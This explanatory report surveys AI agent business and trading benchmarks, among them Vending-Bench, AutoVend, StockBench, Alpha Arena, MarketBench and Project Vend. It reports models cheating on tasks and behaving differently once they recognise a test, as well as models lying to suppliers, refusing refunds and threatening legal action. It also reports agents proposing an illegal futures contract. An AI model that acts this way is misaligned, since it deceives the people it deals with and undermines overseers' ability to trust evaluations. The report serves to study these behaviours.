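The averages also hid some extreme failures, many of which began with a small mistake about deliveries. On the morning a supplier's goods were due, the agent told its helper to stock them, but they would not arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then wrote to the FBI about a financial crime when the $2 fee kept leaving its account. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini described a tool call in ordinary text instead of making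 it, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

The evidence suggests that lack of memory didn't cause the breakdowns. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token context window filled, and the two dates were almost uncorrelated across the nine models. GPT-4o mini did worse when Andon Labs gave it a larger window. These breakdowns have mostly stopped, and the best recent models keep using their tools at a steady rate for a whole simulated year.

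### A harder year in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the original's $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee but runs for 365 days, whereas the original stopped after 2,000 messages. A run ends early in bankruptcy if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten consecutive days. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the leaderboard averages five runs per model.

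The suppliers are also more difficult. Some quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and deliver another, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can, so bargaining matters a great deal. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes Gemini 3 Pro answering a quote of $1.50 per can with a demand for 50 to 60 cents. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs added these problems after running real vending machines.

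The table combines scores from the leaderboard as it stood in September 2026 with later results. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which averages six runs per model. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The last column compares each balance with an estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn.

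| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484.21 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,514.70 ± $1,074 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 ± $2,094 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,936.76 ± $1,181 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628.48 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619.37 ± $1,338 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
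| Grok 4.6 | $9,047.03 ± $1,604 | 14% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but Opus 5's spread is more than $2,000. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is also smaller than Astra's spread. Astra's lead of over $4,300 over Opus 5 is more convincing.

An agent that did nothing would score zero, because it would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt soon afterwards. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, slightly better than doing nothing, but it lost nearly all its starting money.

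Counting inference cost changes the ranking of the models. GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in model fees per simulated year, while GPT-6 Sol costs $104 and earns 93% as much.

### The $63,000 estimate and measured baselines

The $63,000 figure is Andon Labs' estimate, as reported by Epoch AI, of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year, not a score that a person obtained by playing. Someone who knows how the simulator works can calculate the income from a well-stocked, well-priced machine, but a newcomer has to discover which products sell and loses money on mistakes.

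The one person who played the original version gained about $5 a day, while the estimate works out to about $171 a day. The two versions have different rules, and the person played for only 67 days, so much of that gap may have nothing to do with skill. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with the claim that the best model achieves a quarter of human performance. The 26% in the table indicates how much money is left to earn in the simulator, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary shopkeeper would do.

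Measuring a human baseline would be practical. A handful of people with retail experience could each play a full simulated year, which would take about 27 hours at the first player's pace. Researchers could then compare the average and spread of the players' results with those of the models.

A simple program can also provide a baseline. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models each run a simulated network of 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan, and compared them with a fixed-rule program that estimated demand from the past 30 days, restocked weekly and tested small price changes. The program finished with about 211,000 yuan in cash and stock. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, while the other four models each averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

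All 15 of the models' runs made a profit, so without the program they would all have looked successful. Several lost money on logistics. Each restocking visit cost 35 yuan, and in one run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash returned to a campus machine after one day to add four items, although the machine had earned only about 5 yuan since the last visit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the opposite problem. It wasted very little stock, but on average each of its machines was completely empty a quarter of the time.

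The agents did not clearly improve with experience. Shi and colleagues found that in 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, although changes in season and stock may explain some of this. They also found that GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek, while its assets grew about 2.9 times as much.

### What the trend line can forecast

Andon Labs plots the record scores on Vending-Bench 2 by model release date and fits a straight line to them. The line rises by $822 a month and accounts for 95% of the variation in those scores. The fit is close, but record scores can only go up, which makes it easier for a rising line to fit them.

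The line is therefore a better guide to the best score a few months from now than to the score of any particular new model. Several new models have done worse than older ones from the same company. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors but earned much less. Claude Opus 5.5 later finished about $1,900 below Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422.

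Long-term forecasts are much less reliable. If the best score kept rising by $822 a month, it would go from $16,484 to $63,000 in a little under five years. But a model that learned to bargain much better might reach $63,000 sooner, and progress should slow as agents approach the most that one machine can earn.

Andon Labs also extends separate trend lines for Chinese and Western models. In September 2026, the Chinese record was rising by $1,047 a month and trailed the Western record by about 111 days, or roughly $3,000. The gap was closing by $225 a month, so the lines would cross in about 13 months, in October 2027. Because the difference between the two slopes is small, that date is sensitive to small changes in either one. If the Chinese record rose by $50 a month less, the lines would cross about four months later.

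None of these lines is a forecast of income outside the simulator. The simulator's prices and customers stay the same as models improve, but real competitors and suppliers would start using better models too.

### Competition in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can trade or cooperate, but each has its own score. In one set of games in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran machines on a busy street in San Francisco and emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026).

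When agents compete, the best price for each depends on what the others charge. The three agents paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke an agreement to charge at least $2.15 by selling at $2.14, Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus had to match the price or lose those sales, a choice an agent never faces when it runs the only machine.

Earnings were also lower when Andon Labs ran four games with three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, compared with $14,428 when it ran alone. Grok 4.7 fell from $10,537 to $7,930, and Claude Opus 5.5 from $9,235 to $8,094. The Arena uses a different location from the single-machine version, so competition may not explain the whole drop. Arena scores are also hard to compare between games, because an agent can earn more by facing weaker rivals. The single-machine version is better for measuring one model's progress, while the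 Arena is better for testing whether a strategy stays profitable once rivals can respond to it.

### What the simulator leaves out

The customers are the weakest part of the simulation. In the original version, GPT-4o estimated how much people would buy and how they would react to prices, so an agent's income depended partly on one language model's estimates. The Arena result also looks unrealistic, because some people on a busy street would surely buy from the nearest machine without noticing a one-cent difference.

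Real sales data can help make a simulation realistic. Shi and colleagues built AutoVend from six months of a commercial vending company's records. They tested their demand model on eight later weeks of sales from 67 machines, and its predicted total was within 0.7% of actual sales. Its weekly errors for individual machines were much larger, adding up to 47% of sales. Assuming that each machine would repeat its average for the previous four weeks gave errors of 56%.

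However, the simulator's designers did not check how customers respond to price changes. They chose those values themselves, and under their settings a 10% price increase makes a product 20% to 28% less attractive to customers, depending on the type of site. If people in a real office care less about price, an agent could charge more and earn more than it does in the simulator, and an agent that has learned to keep prices low would be following the wrong strategy.

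The vending simulators also assume that people will walk past the machine, whereas a new online business isn't guaranteed any visitors. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models ran 15 real businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and all 15 lost money in the first 77 hours. Three days is too short to compare with a simulated year, but several of the businesses made no sales, which would be unlikely for a stocked machine with reasonable prices in Vending-Bench.

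The original demand model also omits reputation. Its formula has no term for how the agent has treated its customers, so someone who received a bad product is as likely to return as anyone else. Andon Labs lists similar influences on sales for the second version, which adds refund requests. Several models in that version keep money by refusing refunds or lying to suppliers, but a real shop that did the same might lose customers or suppliers.

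Legal duties hardly matter in the simulation either. In one early run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked into permits for a new location and tried to get a tax number. A real business might need both, but here they distracted the agent and contributed to a poor score. A high balance therefore isn't evidence that an agent can register a company, file its taxes or follow food safety rules.

### Models that recognise the test

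Some models now recognise that they are in a simulation. 新智元's article, which summarises a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified its task as a test and recalled the paper behind it. The model also recalled that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. During the simulated year, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question.

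Fable 5.2 was partly right, since the designers did put those problems there, but it still came twelfth. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thought the model's reluctance to take risks explained only part of the result, so it might not do well even if it believed the business was real.

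Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the experimenters added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one unusual task, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a simulated shop.

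Anthropic's own checks suggest that the problem is common. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a related model. But cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

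A model that suspects it is in a simulation could earn less or more than it would in a real shop. It may earn less by trading too cautiously if it suspects a trap, or more by taking risks or breaking promises that it would otherwise avoid if it thinks nobody can get hurt. In *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder argues that a model in a simulation is unlike a person playing a video game, because it is less clear that models reliably tell simulation from reality.

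Researchers could measure the effect by running the same business with and without a statement that it is a simulation, then comparing the balances. Hiding the simulation completely is harder, since the original paper is public and future models are likely to be trained on it.

### What a simulation makes possible

Despite these weaknesses, researchers can learn things from simulations that are hard to learn from a single real shop. Each run of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours of real time, so researchers could watch months of trading in a day. They could also repeat a run with the same machine and starting money. Sonnet appeared to manage the business capably in its best early run but sold nothing in its worst, so either run alone would have been a misleading guide to the model's ability.

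Researchers can also change one condition at a time in a simulation. Andon Labs gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of starting money and found that it sold much less with $100 than with $500. Raising the amount to $2,500 helped only slightly. Removing the $2 daily fee did not increase sales, because the agent often waited for the next day. In a real shop, a landlord would have to agree to the same experiment, and the weather and customers would be different each time.

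Mistakes in a simulation also do no direct harm to outsiders. Haiku's legal threats went to a simulated supplier, and nobody lost a job when a simulated business failed. Researchers can therefore give an agent more freedom than they would with real customers, and study failures that they would have to stop in a real business. Seeing those failures in simulation first is useful if an agent might one day control a company's bank account.

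## Trading and bidding

A trading evaluation can use real market prices, whereas the designers of a simulated shop have to invent its customers. A trading agent makes money if the assets it buys rise in value. In other evaluations, agents bid for jobs, and their income depends on how well they predict their own costs and chance of success.

### Daily stock trading in StockBench

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on US share prices from March 3 to June 30, 2025. Each model started with $100,000 in cash and could buy shares in 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index. The test replays past data, so the models do not trade real shares.

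On each of the 82 trading days, the agent went through four steps:

1. It reviewed all 20 stocks, with their opening prices, up to five recent news articles on each, and its own holdings and recent trades.
2. It chose some stocks for a closer look and received figures such as the dividend yield and the ratio of price to earnings.
3. It decided whether to increase, reduce or keep each holding.
4. The software converted these decisions into shares at the opening price, and sent them back for revision if the agent didn't have enough cash.

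The researchers used three measures:

*final return = (final value − starting value) ÷ starting value*

*maximum drawdown = largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a percentage of the peak*

*Sortino ratio = return ÷ size of typical losses*

The agents were compared with a buy-and-hold strategy, which splits the money equally among the 20 stocks on the first day and makes no further trades. The table gives some of the results, averaged over three runs per model.

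| Strategy | Final return | Maximum drawdown | Sortino ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 2.5% | −14.9% | 0.0309 |
| Qwen3-235B-Ins | 2.4% | −11.2% | 0.0299 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | −11.8% | 0.0420 |
| Buy and hold | 0.4% | −15.2% | 0.0155 |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | −13.1% | 0.0132 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | −14.4% | −0.0069 |

In Chen and colleagues' results, 8 of the 13 models had a higher return than buying and holding, although they write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat that strategy. The best model finished with $2,100 more than the buy-and-hold strategy. The benchmark leaves out trading costs, which would reduce that lead.

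The leads are also small compared with the variation between runs. Kimi-K2 beat buying and holding by 1.5 percentage points, but its returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The set of stocks available mattered even more. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% when it could trade only five stocks and gained 3.2% with ten.

Every model had a smaller drawdown than the buy-and-hold strategy. This may not have required much skill, because the agents started in cash, and an agent that keeps some of its money in cash loses less when the market falls. A baseline with the same average amount of cash would be a fairer test of how well they managed risk.

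### Real money in Alpha Arena

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the AI research lab Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on the price of a cryptocurrency rising or falling. Every two to three minutes, the scaffold sent each model prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, and the model replied with a trade or a decision to wait. The models had no access to news, other tools or human help.

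The models could take leveraged positions worth up to 20 times the money behind them. At that level, a 5% move in the wrong direction loses all of that money. On October 19, 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,259 in its account and bought bitcoin worth about $67,000. The price rose 2.6% in under 16 hours and the position gained $1,756. With gains on other coins, the account was up 23%.

It finished the season down 31%. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an overview on a Chinese news portal, gives the final results after 17 days:

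| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 22.32% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% |

The six accounts together lost about 28% of their money, and the null strategy would have come third. The order had been quite different on October 20, when Grok 4 was up 35.3%, as Bruce reported on the crypto news site ChainCatcher. Frequent trading probably added to some of the losses, since every trade incurs a fee. Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen made 43.

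In the next season, 1.5, which ran from November 20 to early December 2025, eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks. Each model played four versions of the contest with $10,000 in each. One version imposed strict limits on losses, for example, and another showed the models their rivals' rankings. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their $320,000. Qwen, which had won the first season with few trades, made 1,418 trades in a single version. A second full season had not begun by late November 2026.

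Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated scaffold and data platform to have a chance. The models in Alpha Arena's first season traded without such a scaffold or platform.

The University of Hong Kong ran a longer contest in live currency markets. Jiang, Li and colleagues report in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* that after six weeks Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the highest returns among ten model families. GPT and GLM roughly broke even, while Claude, MiniMax and DeepSeek had substantial losses. According to the university's press office, Kimi K2.5 came first while managing risk carefully, and DeepSeek V3.2 used relatively high leverage. An earlier DeepSeek model had come second in Alpha Arena, so DeepSeek's good result there did not carry over to this contest.

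### How long a trading record needs to be

Ross, in *Zero alpha*, doubts that Alpha Arena's first season contains any evidence of skilful trading. A short calculation shows why a contest of this length could hardly have provided any. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk:

*S = (average annual return − risk-free rate) ÷ annual volatility*

The risk-free rate is what the money would earn in a safe investment, and volatility is the standard deviation of the returns. A trader who earns 10 percentage points above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

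A t-statistic compares an average with the uncertainty in it. If returns are independent from year to year, the uncertainty in their average after T years is the volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average excess return by this uncertainty gives:

*t ≈ S × √T*

Researchers often treat a t-statistic of 2 as the minimum for a convincing result, because a trader with no skill would exceed it only about 2% of the time. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and about half of such traders would still fall short at that point.

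| Length of record | Expected t if the true Sharpe ratio is 1 | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days (Alpha Arena, first season) | 0.22 | 9.3 |
| Six weeks (Hong Kong contest) | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Four months (StockBench) | 0.57 | 3.5 |
| One year | 1 | 2 |
| Four years | 2 | 1 |

Recording results more often does not shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck. Daily data provide about 252 observations a year instead of one, but the Sharpe ratio for a single day is smaller by a factor of √252, and the two effects cancel out. Leverage doesn't help either, because it increases the excess return and the volatility in the same proportion. Making many independent trades does help if each has a small advantage, because it raises the Sharpe ratio.

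The same calculation applies to losses. GPT-5's 63% loss shows that it took enormous risks, but 17 days is too short to show that its predictions were worse than chance.

### Market direction, leaked answers and lucky winners

A trader can make money simply because the market rises. An agent that borrows enough to hold 1.5 times its capital in shares gains about 15% before interest when the market rises 10%, beating a buy-and-hold strategy without any insight, but loses about 15% when the market falls 10%. Chen and colleagues found that every agent did worse than buying and holding from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. A test covering only the second period would have made all the agents look like good traders.

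Another problem with replaying past markets is that a model may have learned the outcome during training. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 could correctly describe how Apple's share price moved in 2021 without searching for it. An agent with that knowledge could earn a lot in a replay of 2021 even if it would earn nothing today. They therefore tested the models on months after their training data ended. Those months are now well in the past, so newer models need newer data. Live contests avoid the problem because nobody knows the outcome yet.

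Information can also leak through the way researchers divide their data. Everesteer asked AI agents that trade futures to rank contracts, and scored the rankings from −1 to 1. According to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*, scores on randomly chosen days exceeded scores on a private test by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs. The gap was narrower when the test days came after the training days. Randomly chosen test days fall between days the agent has already learned from, and neighbouring days are often similar.

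The best of many models can look skilled by chance. If 32 traders had no skill and their results were independent, the chance of at least one reaching a t-statistic of 2 would be about 52%. In Alpha Arena's second contest, Grok 4.20 gained 34.59% in its best account but 12.11% across all four, so the other three averaged less than 5%. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading contests. At least one model made money in all 11, but the median model did so in only two. The median is a better guide than the best result for someone who has to choose a model before a contest starts.

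### Misleading information in crypto markets

Some people in a market profit by deceiving others, so a trading agent has to decide which sources to believe. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng et al., 2025) introduces CAIA, a benchmark of 178 questions about cryptocurrency. The correct answers are in public transaction records, but the web also contains false rumours and paid promotion. The agents answer questions but do not trade, so CAIA measures accuracy rather than profit.

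GPT-5, the best of 17 models, answered 27.5% of the questions correctly from memory and 67.4% with 23 research tools. Junior human analysts averaged 80% with the same tools, although they attempted a tenth of the questions. The models often chose poor sources. Google and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of their tool calls, while specialised blockchain tools made up only 35.6%.

One question was how many new tokens people had launched in a month on Pump.fun, a website for creating them. A single request to a blockchain data service would have returned the number, but all 17 models got it wrong. They searched the web and based their answers on outdated blog posts and speculation on social media. A trader who relied on such an answer could buy a token that they wrongly believed was popular.

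Dai and colleagues did not compare the same questions with and without false information online, so it is unclear how many errors came from deception and how many from poor research. The models are also more than a year old. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 39.3% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, and 62.4% correctly at least once in five attempts. The difference matters for trading because a trader who has sent money to a fraudulent project can't try again.

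### What a trading profit shows about earning

Even a long and honest trading record would be weak evidence of whether an agent could earn money by serving customers. A trader on an exchange doesn't have to find clients, design a product or answer complaints, and strangers will trade with it whatever its reputation. A good record would show that the agent can judge prices and control risk. It might also show persistence, as when Claude kept to its plan for the bitcoin trade through 443 consecutive checks. An agent that trades poorly might still succeed at other work, since most people who run good shops would probably be bad at trading cryptocurrency.

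Trading income also depends heavily on capital. StockBench's best return, 2.5% in four months, is worth $2,500 on $100,000 but only $12.50 on the $500 an agent starts with in Vending-Bench. A web designer with $500 can earn much more than $12.50 by selling work.

The returns in these contests also exclude inference cost. At one call every two to three minutes, an agent in Alpha Arena's first season would have made roughly 8,000 to 12,000 calls. At a hypothetical two cents per call, inference would have cost $160 to $245, a third to a half of DeepSeek's $489 profit.

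### Bidding for work in MarketBench

An agent that sells its work has to quote a price before it knows whether it will succeed. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether six models knew enough about themselves to do this. Before attempting each of 93 software repairs, a model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use. The researchers then calculated the lowest price at which it would expect to break even:

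*break-even bid = (token cost + penalty × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success*

The formula follows from a contract that pays only for success and charges a penalty for failure, which was $2 in this experiment. Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 in tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. The agent should bid ($0.10 + 0.2 × $2) ÷ 0.8, or about $0.63. If it overestimates its chance of success at 93%, it will bid about $0.26 and may win jobs that lose money on average. If it underestimates its chance at 63%, it will bid $1.33 and probably lose the job.

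In the simulated auctions, each model bid alone against a random price limit between $0 and $1. It won if its bid was below the limit, and it was paid the limit if its repair succeeded. The last column of the table shows what the model would have earned if it had known which repairs it could do and refused the rest.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect knowledge |
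|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini were equally good at the repairs, but Gemini earned about 50 times as much because GPT-5.2's low confidence made its bids uncompetitive in nearly every auction. A benchmark with fixed prices would have rated them the same. Gemini earned the most here despite its overconfidence. But when the models competed with each other for 50 repairs in a separate experiment, that overconfidence led Gemini to bid aggressively and win jobs that other models were better suited to do.

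The models also underestimated their costs. Gemini predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per repair but used about 56,000. Tokens were cheap compared with the $2 penalty, so this error mattered less than misjudging the chance of success. However, it could bankrupt an agent that agreed to a fixed price for a long project.

Fradkin and Krishnan then showed each model a summary of its record on the other tasks. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates shrank from about 11 percentage points to 6, but average profit went from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. A model has to predict which jobs it will fail in order to turn down bad contracts, and its overall success rate doesn't identify those jobs.

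### Agents as buyers and sellers in Diagon

Winning a job at a sensible price doesn't guarantee full payment. *DIAGON* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a labour market of 25 agents, each of which both posts tasks and works for others. The agents are based on five models and have different skills. Bidders submit a private price and a plan. The winner pays for the computing it uses and delivers the work, and the buyer then chooses to pay anywhere from half the agreed price to all of it.

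Each contract covers ten similar tasks because Liu and colleagues found that contracts for a single task were too small to cover the cost of the tokens agents use to decide whom to hire, what to bid and how much to pay. An agent selling small jobs one at a time could have the same problem in a real market.

Trade made the agents more productive. After subtracting computing costs, each completed task yielded 1.58 times as much value on average as when agents did their own tasks. However, buyers had trouble judging mediocre work, and they underpaid for 14% of the work that met the standard. Buyers with a record of paying well tended to end up richer, perhaps because other agents preferred to work for them, but the correlation doesn't prove this.

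Some rule changes had unwelcome effects. When agents could see which model their trading partners used, they traded much less with agents from other model families, and neither quality nor wealth improved as hoped. Both fell when the poorest agents were replaced more often.

The gains from trade depend partly on generous prices. Liu and colleagues set the reward for a task at five times its usual computing cost, and higher for difficult tasks. Competition in a real market could make margins much thinner. A contractor whose costs are 80% of its bid would lose money whenever a buyer paid only the guaranteed half.

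## How tools and procedures changed an office shop's profits

Project Vend is one of the few real-money trials with results from before and after a change to the agent's setup. The shop that a Claude model ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office lost money in the spring of 2025 and made steady profits from that autumn. In between, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the agent better tools, stricter procedures and two other agents to work with. Newer models also replaced the original one and customers changed their behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tools.

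### How the first shop lost money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers.

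The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout, and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also had a simulated email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking Andon Labs' staff to restock the fridge, which they did for an hourly fee.

The shop's value fell most steeply because the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then wanted one too. The agent had quoted them prices without checking what the cubes cost before buying them.

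Discounts also reduced profits. Employees persuaded the agent to issue discount codes, and it let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. At that rate, a drink the shop bought for $2 and priced at $2.50 would sell for about $1.88, a loss of 12 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

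Some mistakes cost the shop money without appearing as a loss in its accounts. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind, missing a profit of about $85 before delivery costs. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

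At the end of March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this behavior.

Other parts of the job went better. The agent quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service when an employee suggested one, and refused requests for harmful items. To fix the failures, Anthropic suggested stronger instructions, better search tools and a system for keeping customer records. Because Anthropic suggested these changes before trying them at length, the later improvement is better evidence that they helped than it would be if Anthropic had explained it only afterwards.

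### The new tools and procedures

In December 2025, a second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described what had changed.

| Part of the set-up | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agents | A shopkeeper | A shopkeeper, a manager and a merchandise designer |
| Records | The agent's own notes | A database of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
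| Purchase costs | Not always visible | Always visible in the stock system |
| Research | Web search | Better web search, and a browser for checking prices and delivery times |
| Special orders | No required checks before quoting | Required checks of price and delivery time |
| Payment | Self-checkout and Venmo | Payment links as well, so customers could pay before the agent ordered |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco (two machines), New York and London |

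Most of the tools address a particular mistake from the first phase. An agent that can see it paid $60 for a cube is less likely to sell it for $40. A payment link makes it harder for a customer to order something unusual and then refuse to pay. The agent could also set itself reminders and create feedback forms. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so it had to ask a person to make each purchase.

The shop's results improved a great deal. Anthropic's chart of weekly results, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October to December. Anthropic says more cautiously that loss-making weeks were "largely eliminated", and admits that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

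Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, the agent tended to answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to research both before replying. Prices rose and waits became longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy in a human company, where checklists preserve lessons from earlier mistakes.

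In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson suggested going further. If he wanted to maximise profit, he would have the agent find products that sell reliably and reorder them automatically, leaving only a few slots for experiments. This approach resembles the fixed-rule program that beat four of the five models in AutoVend. A shop run this way would probably earn more, but the person who wrote the rules would deserve much of the credit.

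A checklist also doesn't help with questions that aren't on it. An employee asked the agents to agree in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January. The manager agent looked up wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65, with one side paying the other the difference if the price moved. It had researched prices, but a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the law.

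### Merchandise and the manager agent

The merchandise agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other items to customers' specifications. Anthropic considers it a success, partly because it let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drink. Its most popular product, a stress ball with Anthropic's logo, had a profit margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Hats with the shop's brand name lost 50%.

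The shop even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and began engraving logos itself. If the shop did not pay for the machine, its profit on the cubes is overstated, because an independent business would have had to buy one or pay an engraver.

The manager agent was less successful. Anthropic named it Seymour Cash and intended it to pressure the shopkeeper, which had to report to it. The manager could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and it approved or denied financial requests. In one message it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and banned prices with a margin under 50%. It miscalculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

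After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the shopkeeper gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager denied more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

These percentages are not enough to tell whether the shop gained or lost money from the change. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10 in a month, at a total cost of $400. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the cost rises to $640. If the shop instead starts with five refunds, the same percentage changes reduce the cost from $250 to $190. Some refunds may also have resulted from better practice, since a customer who pays in advance needs a refund if the order falls through.

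Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its AI manager. The manager and the shopkeeper used the same model and shared many blind spots, so the manager was a poor check on the shopkeeper. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from business to talk of "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic tightened their instructions. These messages also added to the inference cost, which Anthropic does not report.

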